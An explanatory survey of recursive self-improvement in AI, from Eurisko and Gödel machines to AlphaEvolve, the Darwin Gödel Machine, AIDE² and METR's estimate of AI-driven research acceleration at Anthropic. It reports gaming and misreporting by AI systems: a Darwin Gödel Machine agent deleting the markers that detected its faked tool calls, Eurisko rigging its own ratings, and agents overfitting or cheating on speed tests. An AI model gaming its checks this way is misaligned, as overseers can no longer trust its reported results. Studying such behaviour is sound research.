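If every round of improvement cut training time by 1 per cent, n rounds would reduce it to 0.99ⁿ of the original. Ten rounds would save 9.6 per cent, 69 would halve the time, and about 230 would make training ten times faster. Novikov and colleagues wrote that each feedback loop takes "on the order of months". At one round every three months, halving the training time would take about 17 years. Better algorithms have recently made AI training about three times as efficient each year. Matching that with 1 per cent savings would take 109 rounds a year, or roughly one every three days.

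There is also little reason to expect the same saving every time. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so if this saved 1 per cent of training time, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of it. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would save no more than that 5 per cent. The next round has to improve something else, and engineers have probably already optimised the parts that take the most time. New chips and network designs can also make an optimised routine obsolete.

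Larger savings are possible, especially if better models find better improvements. But cheaper training makes a model more capable only if developers spend the savings on training it further or on more experiments. Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct route, which is to train the next base model on what AlphaEvolve discovers. They describe this as a natural next step that they had not yet taken.

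Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year published in May, describes much wider use. AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next generation of AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes by 20 per cent. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

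It also helped a neural network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. But the review gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether further savings followed the initial 1 per cent. Klarna's result suggests that much larger gains are available in systems that experts have optimised less.

### What people still supply

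People still have to choose the problem and write the starting program and the evaluator. This can be quick for a well-defined mathematical problem. Google DeepMind set up most of its experiments on open problems within hours, though the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested many of the problems and advised on how to formulate them.

Less well-defined problems take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months looking for the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often didn't realize what they had failed to specify until they saw the first results.

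Results also depend on the hints people give the system. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Tao and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and found that a better formulation or a mention of a relevant theorem could decide whether it made progress or got stuck. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), Gideoni, Risi and Gal measured the effect of hints on ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that Sakana AI released in 2025. ShinkaEvolve is designed to use fewer samples than its predecessors by rejecting candidates that are too similar to earlier ones and by choosing between several language models. One of its test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. It found its best known result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice about good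 arrangements, but in only one of three runs without that advice.

Reformulating the problem had an even larger effect. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and optimisation was easier. Every method they tried then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. A system that could reformulate its own problems this well would be much closer to open-ended self-improvement, but in these systems people do that work.

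### Evolution against repeated sampling

Because the language model contributes so much to the results, the evolutionary part may add little. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with two simple methods. The first samples many programs from a model and keeps the best. The second prompts the model for new programs using a random selection of earlier ones that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same problem descriptions, at a cost of $20 for each of nine problems from AlphaEvolve's set.

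Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. The table gives results for the five problems where a higher score is better. The equal-cost comparison excludes AlphaEvolve's results because AlphaEvolve probably used a much larger budget.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
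| Circles in a square | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Points that avoid small triangles | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |

The comparison used only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, so some of the differences may be due to luck. But both simple methods also beat it on eight of ten programming-contest problems. In machine-learning competitions, repeated sampling matched or beat a specialised system in only two of ten cases, while the sequential method did so in six. Showing the model earlier attempts seems to help on some problems, even without selecting the best ones.

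Novikov and colleagues found that selection and reuse matter more. They removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time, tested each version on matrix multiplication, and repeated some of these tests on the sphere problem. Performance fell clearly on both problems when they gave the language model the same initial program every time instead of improved ones. Performance on matrix multiplication also fell when they used only a small language model. So the search and the base model both contributed.

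The two studies are compatible if evolution helps mainly when a good solution requires many successive improvements and the budget is large enough to cover them. AlphaEvolve's matrix program needed 15 mutations, and in the sphere problem none of the methods with a $20 budget came near AlphaEvolve's 593. Evolution can add less when a strong model can write a good program in one attempt.

Evolution has also done better in some other equal-compute tests. Xu and colleagues compared their evolutionary method, which combines parts of different answers, with majority voting and tree search. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 49.4 per cent on competition mathematics, against 46.7 for voting and 43.3 for tree search. On programming problems, the figures were 37.1, 29.4 and 34.0. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it only tied with tree search on mathematics. These gains are useful, but far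 smaller than the gain from replacing random mutation with a language model.

### What the search actually changes

A search can reach a high final score while discovering little. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines added were identical to lines deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in almost every run. Usually only four to six of a run's 100 steps were ancestors of the best program.

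Much of the later progress on mathematical problems came from adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run, kept their structure, and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimisation method in only 24 tests. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run. Changes to a program's overall structure were more likely than the average edit to raise its score, but the systems mostly tuned settings and made small refinements.

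Language models also tend to repeat themselves. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had a model alter a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, without any selection. In 87 per cent of these runs, more than 93 per cent of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Random mutation repeated structures far less. Better prompts or models changed how quickly the repetition set in but did not prevent it. The programs were written in a very simple language for controlling an agent on a grid, and richer languages may allow more variety. Still, the result suggests that the same knowledge that keeps a model's changes sensible also draws it towards familiar designs, whereas the most valuable discoveries may be unfamiliar.

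Systems can also overfit to their evaluators. Pelleriti and colleagues retested contest programs on hidden cases and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, meaning that their public scores had risen without a matching gain on the hidden tests. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score improved while its hidden score fell by 1,610 rating points.

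Random noise can also mislead a search. Gideoni and colleagues used several searches to design scaffolds for a small language model that answers competition mathematics questions. The searches selected scaffolds that had been lucky on a small test set, and these did worse on new questions than simple majority voting. Repeating the tests more times would have identified the better scaffolds, but every step of the search would have required more computation. A self-improvement loop that keeps lucky changes could run for a long time without improving.

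### Letting the search improve itself

Some newer systems try to fix these weaknesses by changing the search procedure. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces an open-source system and reports that it got better results than ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems at equal budgets. Humans still designed its search procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes much further by letting coding agents modify their own code.

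*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a system of the same name that revises its search while working on a problem. After each batch of candidates, an AI agent examines the results and can change how the system picks parents, proposes edits, chooses which candidates to keep, uses its memory and analyses its progress. It can also change the tools it uses to judge its own revisions. The official evaluator and the number of candidates stay fixed.

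Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three other systems on 21 tasks, giving each system the same language model and at most 100 candidates per task. Organon did best on all ten programming-contest tasks, with an average hidden-test score 20.5 per cent above that of EvoX, the strongest competitor, which also adapts its search strategy. It also did best on three of four kernel-speedup tasks. It did worse than ShinkaEvolve and EvoX on two geometry problems, perhaps because it got stuck near good but imperfect arrangements.

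The agent changed its method on every task, usually about 11 times. On one task it introduced a rule that mistakenly kept the five worst candidates instead of the five best. It later found the error and restored a discarded program, and the final winner descended from that program. On the circle problem, the agent found that its programs could not reliably reproduce their best arrangement, so it stored that arrangement as data, which ended a run of 17 attempts without progress.

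On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70 per cent of the improvement came after the first revision. This is consistent with the revisions helping, but the first one usually came after only four candidates, when most of the search was still to come. Ahmed and colleagues did not test the same agent without revisions. Organon could also spend extra computation on analysing its results, so matching the number of candidates did not equalise total computation.

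Organon is recursive within a single task, because a revised agent carries out the next revision. But its base model does not change, and each new task starts with the original agent. Ahmed and colleagues leave the transfer of improvements between tasks to future work.

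## Programs that rewrite their own code, 1981–2026

Organon discards its revised search methods at the end of each task. Lenat's Eurisko was one of the first serious attempts at a program that could keep such changes and build on them. It grew out of AM, a program from the 1970s that used about 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to explore elementary mathematics. AM rediscovered prime numbers but soon stopped producing interesting results. Lenat thought this was because he had written its heuristics for simple concepts such as sets, and they didn't suit the concepts it had reached. So he designed Eurisko to change its heuristics as well as its concepts, and to rate each heuristic by how useful it had been.

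In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Eurisko simulated battles overnight, and Lenat weeded out bad ideas in the mornings. The fleet won, and another won in 1982 under different rules. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40.

Some of Eurisko's changes raised its ratings without producing any discoveries. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that all it did was look for valuable discoveries and add its own name to the list of discoverers. One night, Eurisko gave avoiding errors as high a rating as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. Because the program could edit its own ratings, Lenat had to protect some of the code from changes.

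Eurisko never worked for long without Lenat's help. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown traced AM's early success to its programming language. AM stored concepts as very short programs in Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics were longer, and most small changes to them produced nonsense. Eurisko's language divided each heuristic into many small parts, but this only partly solved the problem.

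Lenat later decided that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. He argued that a program can learn only what is close to the knowledge it already has, and Eurisko had very little. He therefore started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. If he was right, a language model trained on a large part of human writing should be a much better basis for a self-modifying program.

### Proof before every change

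Lenat judged Eurisko's changes by their results. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter rule in *Goedel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware, its goal and the available information about its environment. One part works on ordinary tasks while another searches for proofs about possible rewrites. The machine may replace any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that switching now has a higher expected payoff than carrying on as before.

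A Gödel machine that keeps its current code can continue searching for an even better rewrite, so before it makes a change, it must prove that changing now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber could prove that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof in the machine's formal system, so it will miss any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove.

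A more practical difficulty is that useful changes to an AI system rarely have provable benefits. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. A tool for running tests may help one language model and hinder another, depending on how each was trained. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would need axioms from which it could derive how a network with billions of parameters will behave on new tasks. Nobody knows how to write those axioms, so a better theorem prover would not help.

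### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems replaced proofs with tests. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. It starts with a short program, the improver, which asks a language model for better versions of another program and returns the one with the highest score. STOP then runs the improver on its own code. Some of the resulting improvers used established search methods, such as genetic algorithms, that the original lacked.

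The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to a whole coding agent and adds evolutionary search. It starts with one agent, built from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It archives every new agent that can still edit code, even if the agent scores poorly.

In each round the system picks parents from the archive at random, giving each agent the weight

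1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solved half its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solved a fifth, if neither has any children. Once the better agent has ten working children, the two are about equally likely. The search therefore favours good agents but keeps returning to neglected ones.

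A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a task the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks and, if it still works, continues to a larger set.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, up from the original's 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, much as a harmful mutation preceded EQU in Avida.

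The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part. The Polyglot scores are from the 50 tasks that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| No archive, so each working agent replaces the last | 23% | 14% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
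| Full system | 50% | 38% |

The archive was essential. Self-improvement also helped, but the original agent produced well over half of the total gain on both benchmarks without getting any better at making changes. A run of the full system on SWE-bench also cost roughly $22,000, compared with $10,000 for each of two of these reduced versions, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. One run took about two weeks.

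The base model stayed fixed throughout, and only the scaffold changed. A better base model can outweigh such changes. The agents in the Polyglot tests used OpenAI's o3-mini. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the original scaffold, it solved 32.0 per cent of the tasks, more than o3-mini did after 80 rounds of improvements to the scaffold.

A further experiment produced a clear case of reward hacking. In long sessions, Claude sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result as text instead of using the tool. The researchers had the system work on this problem, and detected fakes using special markers that the scaffold recorded whenever an agent actually used a tool. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. It still faked its tool use, but the fakes could no longer be detected.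 Such cheating was more common when the agents could read the code that checked them. Another agent reduced the problem without cheating but got a lower score, so a search based on the score alone would have selected the agent that cheated.

### Choosing and improving the improvers

An agent that solves many tasks may still be bad at producing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues introduced in October 2025, therefore chooses which agent to modify next by combining the results of each agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from the few descendants that exist so far.

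The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks. But *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine used a different language model, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine's higher score doesn't show that its way of choosing parents is better.

Both systems leave part of the improvement procedure fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 diagnoses failures by following instructions that people wrote and no agent can change. Both systems also suit only coding, because an agent that gets better at coding should get better at editing its own code, but one that gets better at writing poetry probably won't.

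*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), first published in March and revised in November, describes a single editable program in which one part does the task and another decides what to change. The second part can also rewrite itself. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of earlier versions. In one set of runs, hyperagents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers and designed reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. On held-out tests, their accuracy on papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent, and their robotics score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

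The original agent scored zero on paper review only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the improvement is less dramatic than it looks. A better comparison is with a Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions the researchers had rewritten by hand for these tasks. It scored 59 per cent and 0.348, and the differences from the hyperagents were not statistically significant. The hyperagents therefore did about as well as a hand-adapted system, which is useful because nobody had to adapt them.

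The hyperagents also wrote code to record each generation's scores, and kept notes on what had worked. According to one note, a recent version accepted 94 per cent of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far. The next set of changes introduced stricter criteria for rejection. But the hyperagents could not change the base model, the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

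### An agent that does AI research

AIDE² applies a similar loop to agents that do machine-learning research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI (2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*) started with a simple agent that improves a program by editing it and running tests. An outer agent proposed rewrites of this agent's code. Each rewritten agent then worked on a set of research tasks with a fixed dollar budget, and the system kept the rewrite if the agent's average score rose. The scores came from private data that the agent never saw while it worked, so it could not tune its programs to them.

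In eight days the outer agent made 99 proposals, and the system accepted seven. Those seven changes raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent switches between several strategies when one stops making progress. It also gives the language model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. Its prompts are therefore 7 to 50 times shorter on the held-out benchmarks, so it can take more steps for the same money.

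One rewritten agent included a patch to stop a scoring script from crashing on all its test cases whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, but it shows that the agents could alter how the system scored them, as Eurisko's heuristics could.

The run was not fully recursive, however. Weco's engineers had built the outer agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and made all 99 proposals. The improved agents, which used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, supplied the code for the next round but did none of the editing.

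### The cost of testing

Testing accounts for most of the cost of these searches. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) introduces SIFT, a method that reduces this cost by using a language model to compare a new agent's code with that of up to ten strong existing agents. A full comparison costs about 44 cents, while testing the agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6.

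SIFT uses these comparisons to rank the agents. It gives each agent i a strength θᵢ, chosen so that the judge prefers i to j with a probability as close as possible to θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ). An agent three times as strong as another should therefore win 75 per cent of their comparisons. The search can build on high-ranking agents while the slower tests are still running.

With o3-mini as the base model, SIFT scored 35.1 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark after 30 rounds, in a run that took under five hours and cost $150. Three repeats scored between 32.0 and 35.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored lower, at 30.7 per cent after 80 rounds, but SIFT used newer models to write and judge the changes. SIFT also saved much less money than the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 cost suggests, because that figure is for a run on SWE-bench. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on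 Polyglot costs $5, so testing 80 would cost $400.

Even a more efficient search may use more computation than its results justify. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how many tokens (the units of text that language models process) different methods use to improve an agent and to do its work. Each agent worked through a series of tasks and could learn only from those it had finished. The experiments used 105 repository tasks and 89 command-line tasks, with two base models.

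Two of the methods, Meta-Harness and RRSI, rewrite the agent's scaffold. RRSI also limits changes that seem to suit only one benchmark, to prevent overfitting. EvoSkill writes reusable skills, and ReasoningBank stores strategies from earlier tasks. In the simplest method, the model keeps a page of notes and revises it after every four tasks if it failed any of them. The table shows the average accuracy across the four combinations of model and task series, and the total number of tokens.

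| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5% | 0.93 |
| ReasoningBank | 53.6% | 1.00 |
| RRSI | 55.0% | 2.73 |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 |
| Simple notes | 59.2% | 0.95 |

Testing accounted for 75 per cent of Meta-Harness's improvement cost, 78 per cent of EvoSkill's and 94 per cent of RRSI's. Even if proposing changes were free, the total cost would therefore fall by at most 25 per cent for Meta-Harness and 6 per cent for RRSI. In one series of 89 tasks, EvoSkill used 182 million tokens to do the tasks and 497 million to retest its existing versions. Much of the spending also went on changes that no later task used.

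These results are weaker evidence against self-improvement in general than they seem. Each method was run only once per series, and some of the differences are tiny. In one series, the notes beat Meta-Harness by a single task. The series were also short, and the repository agents started again after every 15 tasks. In Meta-Harness's most efficient series, its agent used about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the agent with notes. If it had then stopped searching and kept saving tokens at that rate, it would have needed about 1,700 tasks to make up for the tokens used in the search, but the series had only 89. A company that runs millions of tasks could easily afford the search. Still, the results show that a complicated procedure can be no better than a very simple one.

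### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over to a new benchmark or base model. Its best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although it had never trained on Polyglot. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its base model, the same agent scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0 for the original scaffold. But the scaffold that had improved o3-mini's Polyglot score barely helped stronger models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8, which suggests that it mostly made up for weaknesses those models did not have.

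Scores on the tasks that guide a search also overstate the gain, because the top-scoring agent owes part of its score to luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 percentage points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, but 16.5 on the full benchmark. In SIFT's run with a Qwen model, the best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks and 31.1 per cent on all 225.

The best evidence of transfer comes from AIDE². On all four held-out benchmarks, its final agent matched or beat the one that Weco's engineers had built. Three of the benchmarks covered programming contests, machine-learning competitions and research code, which were similar to the tasks used in the search. The fourth was a different kind of task, improving a physics-based weather model. Srikanth and colleagues tested two improved agents on it, and both found nearly the same solution in all three runs, while the engineers'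 agent found a comparable one at most once.

The researchers also tested for reward hacking by checking whether routines that looked fast in isolation still saved time inside a real training program. By this test, the original agent cheated in 55 per cent of 38 cases, the engineers' agent in 39 per cent and the final agent in 32 per cent. The rate fell between the original and final agents even though the search had not selected against cheating. That fall is more convincing than the gap between the final agent and the engineers' agent, which is only about three cases.

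Improving an agent at one task can also make it worse at others. In *RSI-Env* (2026), agents improved themselves without seeing their benchmark scores. One that aimed to become more knowledgeable raised its accuracy on factual questions from 82 to 88 per cent, but fell from 65 to 53 per cent on difficult science questions. Another that aimed at general improvement rose to 73 per cent on the science questions but fell to 77 per cent on the factual ones. A self-improvement loop would need a very broad set of tests to detect such losses.

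### Do later rounds gain less?

The runs described here are too short to show clearly whether improvement slows down, since none lasted more than 200 rounds. In AIDE², the seven accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. After the first two easy gains, the waits were 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps, so there is no clear sign of a slowdown.

But a series of new records is weak evidence of steady progress. Suppose the scores of 100 agents were independent random draws from the same distribution, with no agent building on another. The kth score would be the highest so far with probability 1/k, so the expected number of records after the first agent would be 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. Srikanth and colleagues did two more complete runs, which accepted two and four rewrites, for an average of 4.3 across all three runs. The held-out results show that the main run made real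 progress, but the number of accepted rewrites alone would not have shown this.

*Hyperagents* gives some evidence that systems improve less when they start from a better point. Over 200 rounds, the system improved a program that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Starting from the original agent, the score rose from 0 to 61 per cent. Starting from a good human-written grader and an improvement procedure from earlier runs, it rose from 67 to 70 per cent, and from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent on the full benchmark. The comparison probably exaggerates how quickly returns fall, because much of the first gain came from learning the answer format and scores near the top of any test are harder to raise.

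### Is the improved system a better improver?

Liu and colleagues point out that an agent can become better at its tasks without becoming better at improving agents. To test whether it has become better at improving agents, researchers have to give the old and new versions the same improvement job and compare the results. STOP, *Hyperagents* and AIDE² all include such a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers only indirect evidence. In the version where the original agent made all the changes, 32.5 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent in the full system. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates how good an agent's descendants are likely to be, but uses the estimate to steer its search. SIFT and *The RSI Tax* measure how well agents do their tasks and what the search costs.

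STOP scores an improver by how much it improves other programs. With GPT-4 as the base model, the average score rose over successive rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 it fell. This kind of self-improvement therefore seems to need a base model above some level of ability, as Lenat's explanation of Eurisko would suggest.

*Hyperagents* tested whether improvement procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics could produce graders for olympiad mathematics. The researchers kept each procedure fixed for 50 rounds, so the test measured only its existing ability. The original procedure made no progress in the typical run, while the evolved ones reached 63 per cent. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave 62 per cent, and transferring only the part that does the tasks gave 10 per cent. The ability to improve agents had therefore developed separately from the ability to do the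 original tasks, and it carried over to a very different task.

This is the strongest evidence in the series that a system can get better at making improvements, but the original procedure was a very weak baseline, since it usually failed even to correct the format of the answers. The advantage also nearly disappeared in a longer test. When both systems could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, the evolved one reached 64 per cent and the original 61, not a statistically significant difference.

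Srikanth and colleagues used a much stronger baseline, the outer agent that Weco's engineers had built. They compared it with the best agent from the first 50 steps of the AIDE² run, now also used as an outer agent. Each had three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same code. The average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but with three runs each this could easily be chance. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would be too expensive.

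Both experiments suggest that an improved agent may reach a given level sooner without eventually reaching a higher one. This could be because the fixed base model limits how good a scaffold can become, though the benchmarks may also limit the scores. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a way to improve the base model by training it on successful program edits from earlier searches. With the search procedure unchanged, the model's average medal rate in machine-learning competitions rose from 39 to 61 per cent after training. The share of held-out scientific problems on which it matched the best known results rose from 50 to 70 per cent. But people designed this training, and it would become recursive only if the trained model then improved the process that produces its successor.

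## AI systems doing AI research, 2024–2026

An agent that edits its own scaffold still depends on a base model it can't change. People at AI laboratories build new base models by collecting data, designing networks, writing training code, running experiments on thousands of chips and deciding which results to trust. By 2026, discussion of recursive self-improvement had therefore moved from programs that rewrite themselves to AI systems that do this work. If a model helps build a successor that is better at this work, the laboratory as a whole improves itself, even though no model edits its own code.

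A laboratory can change everything that determines a model's ability, including its data and learning algorithm. But its progress is harder to interpret than a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. People take part in every round, and the company also hires staff and buys chips, so faster progress could come from any of these.

### Lines of code and days of work

Anthropic calculated that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when the company's model Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster once models could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

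Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) described agents taking on complex tasks and speeding up experiments across the company's research teams. But a laboratory can produce much more code and research without progressing faster if its experiments still wait for chips or the extra work is not very useful.

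Asking employees how much AI helps them is not much better. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's size, wording and framing, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It had good reason to distrust such answers, because experienced programmers in its 2025 trial thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower.

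### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the rate of progress itself. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

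Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's original index gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. It chooses these numbers so that the score a model should get,

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

is as close as possible to its real score. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models had risen on the company's index since October 2025 with how quickly they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

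| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

By the main estimate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years at the earlier pace. METR also judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3.

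It offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the internal models make that reading hard to defend.

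The index relies on benchmarks, which give little information about further gains once models have nearly solved them. METR warned that this was increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks. If α is 1 and a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, one more unit of ability raises its score from 50 to 73 per cent. If the model is already four units above the difficulty, one more unit raises its score only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent. "Twice as fast" also depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings. If a point near the top of the index represents a smaller real improvement than a point lower down, the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

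METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Some researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so.

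### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence and describe some of it in general terms, but outsiders can't check its estimates of algorithmic progress or the reasons for its 80 per cent figure. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not necessarily settle the question.

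The assessment was still more independent than the companies' own figures. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the project, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

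Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is weaker than a finding that no bottleneck exists, especially since the details of METR's analysis aren't public.

Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated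 a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to show much about self-improvement. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is much wider, so the public evidence is consistent with both a modest speed-up and a very large one.

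### How much faster researchers would have to work

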